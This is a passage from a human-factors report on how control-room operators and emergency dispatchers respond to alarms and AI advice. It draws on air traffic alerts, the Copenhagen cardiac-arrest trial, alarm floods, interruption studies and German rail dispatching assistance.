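*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, used voice recordings to examine how controllers responded to conflicts. Of 394 aircraft that received some response, about 91% got a traffic advisory or a formal safety alert over the radio, but only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. A study based on radar data would count many of the aircraft that got no such instruction as having received no response.

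Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, which sound when an aircraft is too close to the ground or is about to be. The data came from en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports.

| Alert | Setting | Number | No response found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | En route | 231 | 62% |
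| Conflict | Terminal | 376 | 44% |
| Low altitude | En route | 46 | 91% |
| Low altitude | Terminal | 132 | 61% |

About two-thirds of the aircraft that received a response from controllers received it before the alert sounded. Some of these alerts occurred because software needs time to register a turn. The controller had already spotted the conflict and ordered a turn, but the aircraft was still starting to change direction.

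*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) calls the alerts in the last column of the table unnecessary. The 2007 report goes further and estimates that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers nothing useful. This estimate seems to combine the 62% of alerts that received no response with the 67% of the remaining 38% that came after the controller had acted. The same method gives 81% for terminal conflict alerts, and 97% and 87% for the two kinds of low-altitude warning.

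These are estimates of needless alerts, and they are weak evidence of how often controllers ignored advice. A controller who did not respond may have seen the alert and correctly judged it harmless. Of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts, 52% were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements, for which the controller was often right not to respond. In other cases the pilot may have been talking to a different controller. But the controller may also have missed the alert, and the situation may have resolved itself by luck, and the recordings look the same in all these cases.

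Slow responses are ambiguous too. When a controller's first response to a conflict alert was an instruction given after the alert sounded, the median delay was 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues interpret the delay as time spent watching how the situation developed. Counting only responses within a minute would have classed most of those alerts as ignored.

No loss of separation or similar error followed any of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings in the wider sample. That is reassuring about ordinary days, but it means the sample contains no case in which ignoring an alert led to harm. Accident investigators, by contrast, see only the cases that ended badly. AIN's *NTSB Has 'Serious Concern' With ATC Alerts* (2006) reports on a US National Transportation Safety Board review of 11 accidents. In several of them, the software gave a timely warning but the controller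 did not pass a proper alert to the pilot. One was the October 2004 crash of a Learjet into a mountain, which killed all five people aboard. Neither collection is enough to estimate how often controllers overlook an alert that matters. That would require a large sample of true alerts, including those that ended harmlessly.

Controllers may escape the effect seen so clearly in students because they watch the traffic all the time and often see a conflict before the alert, which makes the alert a backup. Checking it takes a glance at a screen they are already reading. The students with the awkward gauge had much more to gain from relying on the alarm instead of monitoring the gauge themselves.

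Professionals may also tolerate only so many false or needless alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, 313 of them judged false. According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic organisations to switch off their safety systems completely, so their controllers no longer get the true alerts either.

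### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

A randomised trial can show what controllers would have done without an alert, which operating records can't. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report such a trial in emergency dispatch. They tested a speech model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. The sooner a dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest, the sooner they can coach the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

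From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer randomly assigned calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest to one of two groups. In one half, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other the system recorded the alert but hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once. The main analysis covered the 654 calls in which a national register later confirmed an arrest, after excluding some calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation.

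| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model's advice had no clear effect on dispatchers, even though the model detected 85.0% of arrests across all the calls it processed and dispatchers detected 77.5%.

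Part of the gap comes from how the trial selected calls. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers working without help already recognised 90.5% of those, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10. A rough 95% interval calculated from their counts runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, which rules out a very large benefit but leaves a modest one possible. Dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests, and would have missed about 30 at the rate of dispatchers whose alerts were hidden.

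Alert timing explains some of the result. On average the alert appeared about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, so it was not generally too late. But when the alert was hidden from dispatchers, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing it saved hardly any time. Twenty seconds is short during a conversation, and a dispatcher who was already asking whether the patient was breathing may have preferred to wait for the answer, which would have settled the matter anyway.

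Late alerts are a poor explanation for the 22 arrests that dispatchers never recognised. The alert came after 1.4 minutes on average, and the average call lasted nearly seven, so dispatchers probably had time to reconsider in most of these calls. A few alerts may still have arrived at the very end, but more likely dispatchers did not believe the alert or did not notice it.

The dispatchers had some reason to disbelieve the alerts. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, so although the model wrongly flagged just 2.6% of calls without an arrest, only 17.8% of its alerts were true. Over the 16 months, the whole centre saw about five alerts a day, of which roughly one was true, so an individual dispatcher would seldom have seen the model proved right. The model also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so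 dispatchers could not tell which words had triggered an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had accepted every alert in both groups, they would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or 28 extra responses for each extra arrest. A health service might well accept that ratio, since the number of ambulances dispatched in this way would have risen by only 2.7%. But that decision is for the service to make and explain, and Blomberg and colleagues write that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more training.

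The same dispatchers handled calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on the calls where it was hidden. That would have made the benefit of the alerts look smaller than it was.

More trials would help, but Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch among research published from January 2021 to August 2026. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions at two Swedish centres when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button, and in a random half of cases the screen then marked the patient at highest risk.

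Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient in the worst condition, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. They chose the model's top patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the ranking and 54.0% when they could not, so the advice clearly changed decisions. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial early and warn that whether the result is significant can depend on the random seed used in handling missing data. Dispatchers also appear to have repeated requests when the computer withheld the ranking. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

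The Swedish result doesn't show that dispatchers trust advice more when they ask for it, because too much else differed. Those dispatchers ranked patients after the calls, when no caller was waiting for the next question, and they had more room for improvement. They also didn't have to decide whether an alert was false, since some patient always had to be ranked first.

### Alarm floods

The number of alerts can hardly have been the problem in Copenhagen, where there were five a day. In a process plant, by contrast, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms, nearly all of them correct, which engineers call an alarm flood. Pressure rises in one vessel, flow drops in the next, pumps trip, and each change crosses its own alarm limit.

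Industry guidance sets targets for the number of alarms per operator. The long-standing benchmarks in EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial plant users, treat an average below one alarm in ten minutes as very likely acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable. EEMUA 191 classes more than 100 as excessive and says operators will probably give up using the system. The 2016 edition of the American standard ISA-18.2 has similar targets of about one alarm in ten minutes on average, two at most, and less than 1% of the time in flood, which it defines as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes. These targets are rules of thumb for judging a plant, not exact limits on what an operator can handle, and an acceptable average can hide a short period with far too many alarms.

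Alarms far exceeded such limits before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant. During the recovery, a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the first disturbance, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they had split the alarms and taken five seconds to read and acknowledge each one, they would have needed eleven and a half minutes, leaving no time to deal with the cause.

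Besides the flood of alarms, the operators had no good overview of the process on their screens, and the false valve reading misled them, much as a wrong breaker status misled the Czech dispatchers in 2025. A flood makes this kind of error harder to find because the alarm that contradicts the false reading scrolls past with the rest. Even an operator who trusts every alarm can miss it.

### When silence means failure

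Missing alarms contributed to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 14:14. According to the final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the operators did not know this and kept treating the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was in order.

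At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy's operators about a line that had briefly disconnected a few minutes earlier. The operators had no alarm for it and discounted the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines failed after touching trees. Computer staff knew that servers had crashed but had not told the control room that it had lost its alarms. Shortly after 16:05 another major line tripped and the failures spread across the region.

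Most of the control system collected valid measurements throughout, and an operator who opened the right display could have seen that the lines were out of service. But the automatic alerts had failed, and nothing else prompted operators to check.

In Meyer's terms this was a failure of reliance, but the operators were not being unreasonable. They had good reason to trust silence until 14:14 and none afterwards, and they could not hear the difference. An AI assistant that only pushes alerts has the same weakness. If it shows nothing, it may have found no problem, lost its data or crashed. In Copenhagen the speech model failed to process a quarter of all emergency calls because its servers were too small, and unless an alert appeared, the dispatcher could not tell whether the model was running. The dispatchers did not depend on the model, but if they had come to expect an alert for every cardiac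 arrest, people could have died because of the outages.

An alert system therefore needs to show at all times that it is working, for example by displaying when it last completed a check. It also needs a separate alarm that sounds when those checks stop and that does not depend on the software it monitors. Operators who routinely check the grid displays can also notice a problem that no alert has reported.

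### Fewer, ranked and graded alerts

Cutting false alerts is the best-supported remedy, because false alerts reduce both compliance and reliance in experiments. But it can be hard to do. For half of the Copenhagen model's alerts to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.6% to below 0.6% while it still caught 85% of cardiac arrests. Raising the alert threshold alone would make the model miss more arrests, and those might be the ones that dispatchers also find hard to recognize.

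For alerts that are correct but needless, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend letting controllers suppress the alert once they have dealt with the conflict. The alert would return if the situation got worse. They also propose alerts that become more prominent as the danger grows. Both ideas fit their finding that controllers usually act before the alert, but they did not test either one.

Ranking alarms by priority works only if most alarms rank low. At Milford Haven 87% of the configured alarms had high priority, compared with the about 5% that ISA-18.2 suggests, so the label could hardly help operators choose among them. Grouping, which gathers the alarms from one fault under a single heading, should help in an alarm flood because operators could read one heading instead of fifty lines. But a large fall in the number of alarms on the screen doesn't show that operators find the cause any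 sooner, and a wrong grouping could hide a second fault under the first.

Likelihood alerts show how probable an event is, for example with amber for a possible conflict and red for a probable one. The operator can then respond quickly to red and check amber when time allows. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) that such alerts could help people divide their attention better between a tracking task and a monitoring task. The results with aircraft traffic are less encouraging. Colcombe compared two-stage and three-stage alerts and found that the extra stage did not make up for the harm done by a low threshold with many false alarms.

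The Swedish dispatch trial tested the idea on working dispatchers. The mark beside the highest-risk patient was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. Spangler and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have been right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones if they had always followed the model. But they followed red marks 81.7% of the time and orange marks 80.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps they treated the colours alike because both look like warnings and the screen marked one patient in either case. If they had followed the model on red and used their own judgement on orange, they would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had always followed it.

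## Interruptions and where advice appears

A true and useful message can still do harm if it interrupts other work. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an airline crew in Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist to take new taxiing instructions and a wind-shear warning from air traffic control. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps set wrong, and crashed. The wind-shear warning may also have misled them in the air, because they mistook the effect of the flaps for wind shear.

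Designers can change how a message interrupts someone and where it appears on the screen without changing its content. This makes delivery attractive to work on, because improving the content usually requires a better forecast, which is hard to get.

### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane distinguishes four methods by what determines the moment of interruption. With immediate interruption, the message interrupts the person at once. With negotiated interruption, the system announces that something is waiting, and the person decides whether and when to deal with it. With mediated interruption, a go-between, usually software, estimates how busy the person is and holds messages until a better moment. With scheduled interruption, messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes. Negotiated interruption is a hybrid, and the other three are pure push delivery.

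To compare the four methods, McFarlane had 36 people, most of them students, play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times in three different places, and one missed bounce lost the jumper. The interruptions were matching tasks, in which the player picked the shape that matched another by colour or form. Each trial of four and a half minutes had 59 jumpers and 80 matching tasks, or one task every 3.4 seconds. A matching task completely hid the game, which kept running. Everyone practised for about an hour and then used all four methods.

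| Method | How the matching tasks arrived |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Each task appeared as soon as it arose |
| Negotiated | A blank task flashed for 0.15 seconds, and the player pressed a key to open or hide the queue |
| Mediated | Software counted the jumpers on screen and held tasks back, without notice, while there were many |
| Scheduled | All waiting tasks appeared every 25 seconds |

Negotiated interruption gave the best overall performance. Players finished the matching tasks slightly sooner with immediate interruption, so McFarlane recommends it where small differences in timeliness are critical. Neither mediated nor scheduled interruption was best on either measure. The schedule alone delayed tasks by an average of about 12 seconds before the player saw them, and they then appeared about seven at a time.

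The result for mediated interruption is a poor guide to what a better mediator could do. Each jumper needed attention for nearly 14 seconds, so about three were in play at a time and the software seldom found a quiet moment to interrupt. It also counted jumpers but ignored their positions, although it is safer to look away from three people in mid-air than from one who is about to land. But McFarlane also cites the objection that a mediator gives people the new job of supervising it.

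Negotiated interruption was the only method that let players leave a queue of matching tasks half finished and return to the game. With the other three, they had to clear the queue first. Some of the benefit of negotiated interruption may therefore have come from being free to leave rather than from choosing when to start. A control-room designer can offer both with an advice window that the operator can put aside and reopen at the same place.

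No matching task was more urgent than another, so McFarlane's players could decide when to switch by looking only at the game. But an operator who sees a notice has to know how long the problem behind it can wait.

### Telling the operator what is waiting

In *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management*, Ho, Nikolic and colleagues tested whether that kind of information helps. Forty-eight students with no air traffic experience directed simulated aircraft by text message. They kept aircraft apart, changed their altitudes, handed them over to neighbouring sectors and reported any that left their route.

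A flashing red box signalled each interruption, a task in which students counted the fast pulses in a series of fast and slow ones. The pulses were flashing circles, beeps or vibrations on the wrists. Urgent tasks started as soon as the student acknowledged the box. Other tasks could wait for up to two minutes, and the three groups of students had different information about them. One group had none, another could click to see the task's priority, its form (sight, sound or touch) and the time left to do it, and the third saw all this automatically.

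| Information about the waiting task | Late or missed handovers | Traffic conflicts | Route deviations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 4 | 89% |
| On request | 22 | 4 | 81% |
| Automatic | 15 | 1 | 94% |

All three groups scored 90% to 92% on the counting tasks, so the automatic group's better traffic control did not come from neglecting the interruptions. The difference between 38 and 15 handovers is statistically significant, but the on-request group's 22 does not differ significantly from either. There were too few conflicts and route deviations to show more than a trend.

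It is fairly clear that two tasks compete when both need the eyes. Students who knew what was coming sensibly put off the visual tasks for 22 seconds on average, against about 15 for sounds and vibrations, and tried to finish their traffic work first. When students did a counting task and traffic control together, their counting got worse for circles and vibrations but not for beeps.

Students in the on-request group evidently wanted the information. They asked for it within two seconds in 61% of cases, even though they had to look away from the traffic to click. Clicking may have reduced the benefit, but the experiment was too small to tell.

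The time left on a counting task in this set-up was always correct, but in a control room the time left before an overload is a forecast. This difference probably matters more than the students' inexperience. If a notice shows ten minutes and the line overloads in six, the operator will have planned around the wrong number. Displaying a range or the earliest plausible time would be safer. The counting tasks also had nothing to do with the aircraft, while a real alert may change what the operator should do in the interrupted job.

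Ho and colleagues use Latorella's classification of responses to interruptions, which is useful for interpreting field data. People may miss an interruption, misunderstand it and let it go, or understand it and deliberately leave it. They may also stop their other work to deal with it immediately, or fit it into that work. The first three responses look identical in a log because the operator did nothing in each case, but they call for different remedies, and deliberately leaving a message may be the right choice.

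### The four methods in the overload scenario

In the overload scenario, the operator needs about four and a half minutes before either remedy can start. The overload is due at 14:20, so they must turn to the problem by about 14:00:30 to use redispatch, or by about 14:10:30 to use reconnection.

| Method | What happens | Remedies left |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At 14:00 a window covers the switching plan | Both, if the operator drops the switching job within half a minute |
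| Negotiated | At 14:00 a short notice names the line and gives 14:10 as the latest time to open it; the operator finishes the current step and opens it at 14:02 | Reconnection, with about eight minutes to spare |
| Mediated | The software detects the switching job and holds the message until the pause at 14:02 | Reconnection, with about eight minutes to spare |
| Scheduled | The message waits for a quarter-hourly review at 14:15 | Neither; the operator can only draw on batteries or trim consumption |

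Interrupting the operator immediately is justified only if redispatch is justified. If reconnection would solve the problem just as well, the operator gains nothing by leaving the field crew at 14:00 rather than waiting until 14:02 to look at the forecast.

Negotiated and mediated interruption look equally good in the table because the pause comes early. If the crew ran into trouble and the pause came at 14:12, a mediator that simply waited for it would also lose the reconnection. McFarlane's mediator limited this kind of delay by releasing the tasks once more than six were waiting, however busy the player was. A grid tool would need a deadline instead, such as 14:09. Negotiated interruption can also fail if the operator means to open the notice but forgets, so the notice should return more prominently as the deadline approaches. The clear advantage of negotiated interruption is that the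 operator knows at 14:00 that something is wrong with another line, which may be reason enough not to begin a long new step.

The best channel is less obvious. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that sound works better for someone whose eyes are busy, but this operator is also on the telephone to a crew whose safety depends on hearing the next instruction. A distinct tone with a few words on the screen is probably the least bad choice, and a spoken message is probably the worst.

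A fixed schedule suits advice that can wait, such as a change to tomorrow's maintenance plan. For everything else, the software could choose the method based on how much time is left, interrupting immediately when there is almost none and negotiating the timing with the operator when there are several minutes. It would have to measure the time left until the last moment the slowest remedy worth keeping open could start and still work, rather than until the overload itself.

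### A separate window in German rail dispatching

Germany's rail infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, has been piloting an assistant whose advice arrives outside the system that dispatchers normally use. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes it from within the company. Train dispatchers monitor long corridors or whole networks and decide, for example, which of two trains should go first. Signal setters, each responsible for a smaller area, carry out those decisions and handle the direct safety work. A conflict can mean that two trains are due on the same section of track, that a train is off schedule or that its track is closed.

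The assistant starts with a snapshot of the trains, their routes and the available track. It then searches for the plan that causes the least delay at scheduled stops, taking train priorities into account, usually for the next 20 minutes. The search is limited to 60 seconds, and the software uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible plan. Machine learning supports the search by predicting speed profiles that give it a head start. Zieger and Richta chose mathematical optimisation for the decision itself because DB InfraGO must treat train companies equally, and a learned model's output is hard to explain or defend.

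The trains have moved by the time the search ends, so the software checks the plan against their latest positions before it issues any advice. It may recommend that two trains swap order, or that one takes another track or line. The dispatcher then has to do the following:

1. Read the recommendation in an additional window beside the central control system. It gives the trains, the place and the time left to act.
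2. Search for that place and those train numbers in the central control system.
3. Judge whether the recommendation makes sense.
4. Telephone the signal setter responsible and pass on the instruction.

Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory. They report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in the "major stress situations with high conflict density" for which DB InfraGO wanted the assistant.

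An example with invented but plausible times shows why this could happen. Suppose the dispatcher takes 10 seconds to read a recommendation, 20 to find and judge the situation, and 60 to make the telephone call. Ten recommendations an hour would then take 15 minutes, and forty would take the whole hour, leaving no time for other work. Each recommendation takes the same amount of time, but the dispatcher has time for fewer of them as conflicts multiply.

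This is the most useful field evidence on where advice appears, but it is a thin observation by the people who built the tool. Zieger and Richta give no acceptance rate or count of recommendations, and they do not compare delays with and without the advice. The assistant was active in six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Conditions in these areas varied a great deal, so even a single overall rate would have hidden much of that variation.

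Dispatchers may also leave advice unused for reasons other than the extra work. Dense traffic makes the optimisation harder and gives the situation more chances to change during the 60-second search, so the recommendations may be worse or more out of date when dispatchers are busiest. Experienced dispatchers may also have settled on their own solution before the window shows one. In Latorella's terms, dispatchers may be missing the advice or deliberately leaving it, and leaving it could be the right decision. The window has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for anonymous feedback, but a dispatcher with no time to telephone a signal setter is unlikely to press one. A log of when dispatchers looked up the trains and when they called would be more informative.

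DB InfraGO plans to build the advice into the central control system. A warning symbol would appear at the conflict on the dispatcher's normal display, and clicking it would open the recommendation and its effects. If the dispatcher accepted the recommendation, the system would forward it to the signal setter, who could also accept or reject it. The two would need to phone each other only if they disagreed. The plan depends on PRISMA, a new central control system, going live first. DB InfraGO then intends to add the assistant in stages.

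This would be negotiated interruption in McFarlane's sense, and it would also remove the search and most of the calls. If use of the advice then rose, DB InfraGO could not tell from a simple before-and-after comparison which change was responsible, or whether the new control system had helped for some unrelated reason. Rolling out the system area by area gives it a chance to separate these effects, for example by adding the symbol in some areas before the digital link to signal setters.

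A rise in acceptance would not necessarily be an improvement either. A telephone call is slow, but the dispatcher has to explain the plan to someone who knows the local tracks and may object. With two buttons, the dispatcher may count on the signal setter to catch a mistake, while the signal setter assumes the dispatcher has already checked. DB InfraGO would need to track delays after accepted and rejected advice, as well as the number of clicks.

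### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared several control-room interfaces under more controlled conditions. Its 92 volunteers, split equally into four groups, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper booklet | No |
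| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper booklet | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering. They trained for an hour, then spent about an hour dealing with three faults. In the first, an automatic pressure control failed and they had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, a temperature control failed and they had to call a supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the plant made the repair. For the fourth group, the AI looked for anomalies and put suggested actions on a support panel, next to the alarm list and the ordinary procedures.

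*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI support could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but might reduce situation awareness as people came to depend on the guidance. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, which compares 47 participants with and without the AI, also reports better performance and lower workload. Situation awareness improved in the scenarios tested, but the paper warns of a potential loss.

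One reason to be cautious about the situation awareness results is that the project measured awareness in two ways. During each scenario, participants answered questions about what was happening, what they planned to do and what they expected to happen next. Afterwards, they rated their own awareness. People given a clear suggestion may feel well informed but still be unable to explain the fault. The answers matter more to a control-room manager than the ratings, because an operator who cannot explain the fault cannot tell when the suggestion is wrong.

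The comparison between the third and fourth groups is limited as evidence about delivery because the fourth group received different content as well as an additional message on the panel. The AI selected the relevant procedure, shortened it and adapted it to the state of the plant. Any improvement could come from that selection, from the earlier warning or from the suggestion's position on the screen. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes because everyone in the fourth group received the suggestions in the same way.

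Comparing the second and third groups comes closer to testing delivery alone. Both had prioritised alarms and procedures in a similar written format, but one group had the procedures on paper and the other had them on screen. Participants with the paper booklet rated the support from their procedures slightly higher than any other group did, including the one with AI. The difference is small and the ratings are opinions, not measures of performance, but they are a reason to doubt that moving instructions onto a screen automatically makes them more helpful.

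Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at once, even though it was on a panel they were using. Many preferred the ordinary screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure.

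That last group used the advice as a fallback under time pressure, as a designer might hope. The dispatchers Zieger and Richta describe did the opposite, dropping the advice when they were busiest. The difference may depend on whether the advice saves work or adds to it. In the simulated plant, a short suggestion replaced a long procedure, whereas in German dispatching each recommendation led to a search and a telephone call. This explanation is a guess from two very different settings, but DB InfraGO's planned changes could test it.

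Participants who tried to follow the AI and the screen procedure together sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues attribute this partly to redundant information. A designer could avoid the redundancy by marking the relevant steps in the ordinary procedure instead of presenting a second, shorter procedure beside it. The operator would then also see which steps the AI had left out.

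Recording whether participants used the advice was also awkward. The researchers added a purple button that participants had to click to acknowledge a suggestion, which turned the button white. Before that, participants had no such feedback, and some gave up on the AI in frustration and followed the screen procedure. But participants with the button often forgot to click it, so an analysis based only on clicks would count them as ignoring advice they may have followed.

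People did not reliably follow advice from a human either. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none of them focused on it exclusively. A clear spoken instruction was not enough while other alarms were still active on the screen, which suggests that when an AI recommends focusing on one problem, the display would also need to quieten the other alarms.

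A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same suggestions at the same moment and vary only where they appear. One group might see them on the plant diagram beside the faulty valve, another in the alarm list and a third on a separate panel. Eye tracking, which the Turin and Dublin team already used, could show how long each group took to notice a suggestion and distinguish people who missed it from people who read it and disagreed.

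### Gathering alerts into tasks

A more ambitious approach is to redesign the whole screen so that advice no longer competes with a dozen other applications for the operator's attention. Marot and colleagues call their task-based screen hypervision. In ordinary supervision, each application shows its own data and alarms, and the operator works out which belong together. Marot and colleagues think this is manageable with up to about ten applications, but not with many more. Hypervision software would combine related data and alarms into tasks and show them in a single interface.

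In the overload scenario, the operator would see one task for the threatened line. It would contain the forecast, the simulations of reconnection and redispatch, and the planned switching job if that affected the result. The software could create the task from a forecast well before any alarm, and the operator could pause it and return later. The software would also record the decision, which would help distinguish a deliberate refusal from an oversight.

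The other main idea is routing tasks between operators. Several operators often act on the same grid, and Marot and colleagues want them to be able to share tasks and pass them on. A free colleague could take the overload while the first operator finished switching with the field crew. McFarlane mentions a similar form of mediation, in which a proxy handles interruptions for the user, but did not include it in the experiment. Passing the task on would prevent most of the harm from the interruption, provided that the operators always knew who had it. If each thought the other had taken it, nobody would deal with it, which would be worse than a window appearing at a bad time.

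The design combines mediated interruption, in which software ranks the tasks, with negotiated interruption, in which the operator decides when to open one and can change the order. Experiments give these features some support. McFarlane's participants did best when they could choose when to switch tasks, and participants in Ho and colleagues' study did better when the system automatically showed them a waiting task's priority and deadline. But each experiment tested a single feature on simple tasks. The experiments do not show that software can correctly group the alarms from a real disturbance, or that operators would notice when it grouped them incorrectly.

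Marot and colleagues report no test of hypervision with operators. They point to OperatorFabric, an open-source framework for such an interface, but working software is not evidence that operators make better decisions. They suggest evaluating performance, usability and how much operators learn. They would begin with routine, time-consuming tasks, where mistakes matter less and operators can get used to the assistant.

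That is a sensible order for introducing the tool, though it leaves the hardest case until last. During the Czech incident of 2025, a task for the overloaded line could have gathered its loading, the failed switching searches and the redispatch simulation in one place, but the data from the power stations would still have been missing. A tidy heading over an incomplete account of the cause might even have made the situation look more settled than it was, so the display would need to show which measurements were missing.

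### What official guidance recommends

Cybersecurity agencies have begun to give advice that affects these designs. In 2025, CISA in the US and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They warn that AI can generate alarm errors that distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further mistakes. In a worked example on generator maintenance, they require false alarms to be rare and alarms to include the context operators need to act on them.

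This and the agencies' advice to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones both fit the evidence on false alerts. The call for context fits Ho and colleagues' results. But "actionable" needs a more exact definition in a control room. DB InfraGO's recommendations seem actionable because they name the trains, the place and the time left, but dispatchers still don't use them when acting on them takes too many steps.

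CISA and its partners recommend that dashboards for monitoring an AI system ideally be part of the operator's existing screens. This is consistent with the German experience, although the recommendation concerns checks on the AI's performance, not the display of its advice. It is also useful because an operator is more likely to notice that the AI has stopped working if its status is on a screen they already watch.

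The agencies also suggest that operators and engineers handle recommendations from passive AI systems through an existing change-management process. That suits their maintenance example, in which the AI is meant to predict a failure 30 days ahead. It would be too slow for a line that may overload in 20 minutes, or two trains that will meet at a junction in ten. Operators must be able to complete the review during such events, which requires agreeing beforehand on the kinds of action they may take on the AI's advice and the checks each one needs.

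The guidance also uses "push" in a different sense, to describe a "push-based" architecture in which the control network sends data out to an AI system so that the AI has no lasting access to the network. This protects the plant if an attacker takes over the AI, but it can make it harder to deliver advice well. An AI tool outside the network cannot place a symbol directly on the operator's main display, because the advice first has to get back into the network. The easiest solution is a separate screen, but operators would then have to do the same searching and retyping that hampers dispatchers in Germany. A narrow, checked channel that carries only recommendations back to the display could avoid that work without letting the AI operate any equipment.

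## Requested advice compared with advice offered unasked

Requested advice does not interrupt the operator, but the operator must do more to get it, and an operator who never asks gets no help.

### What asking requires

To benefit from a pull system, an operator must suspect a problem, know the tool can help with it, have time to phrase a request and be able to judge the answer. In the overload scenario, suspecting the problem is the hardest part, because the operator's switching job gives no sign of trouble on a different line.

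Several things must happen before an operator asks for advice, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators suspect a developing problem in 60% of cases, think of the tool in 80% of those, and have time to ask in 70% of the cases where they think of it. Only about a third of problems then lead to a request. If a busy shift cuts the chance of suspecting a problem to 40% and the chance of having time to ask to 35%, the figure drops to about one in nine. Improving the tool's answers would not help with the problems that operators never ask about.

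In return, operators can word the question themselves. This operator could ask for a way to relieve the threatened line without changing anything at the substation where the crew is working. An unrequested recommendation might involve changes at that substation, because the software may not have information about the crew.

The earlier figures for the overload give a rough idea of when each form of delivery is better. By 14:08 a new forecast may have raised the probability of an overload, P, to 0.35. Pushing an alert then averts a loss, L, of 80 if the forecast is right and has an interruption cost, C, of 12, so it is worth 0.35 × 80 − 12 = 16. If the operator would ask in time with probability r, and asking takes no effort, pull is worth r × 28. Pull is therefore better only if the operator would ask in more than 57% of such cases. In general, pull is better when

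r > 1 − C/(P × L)

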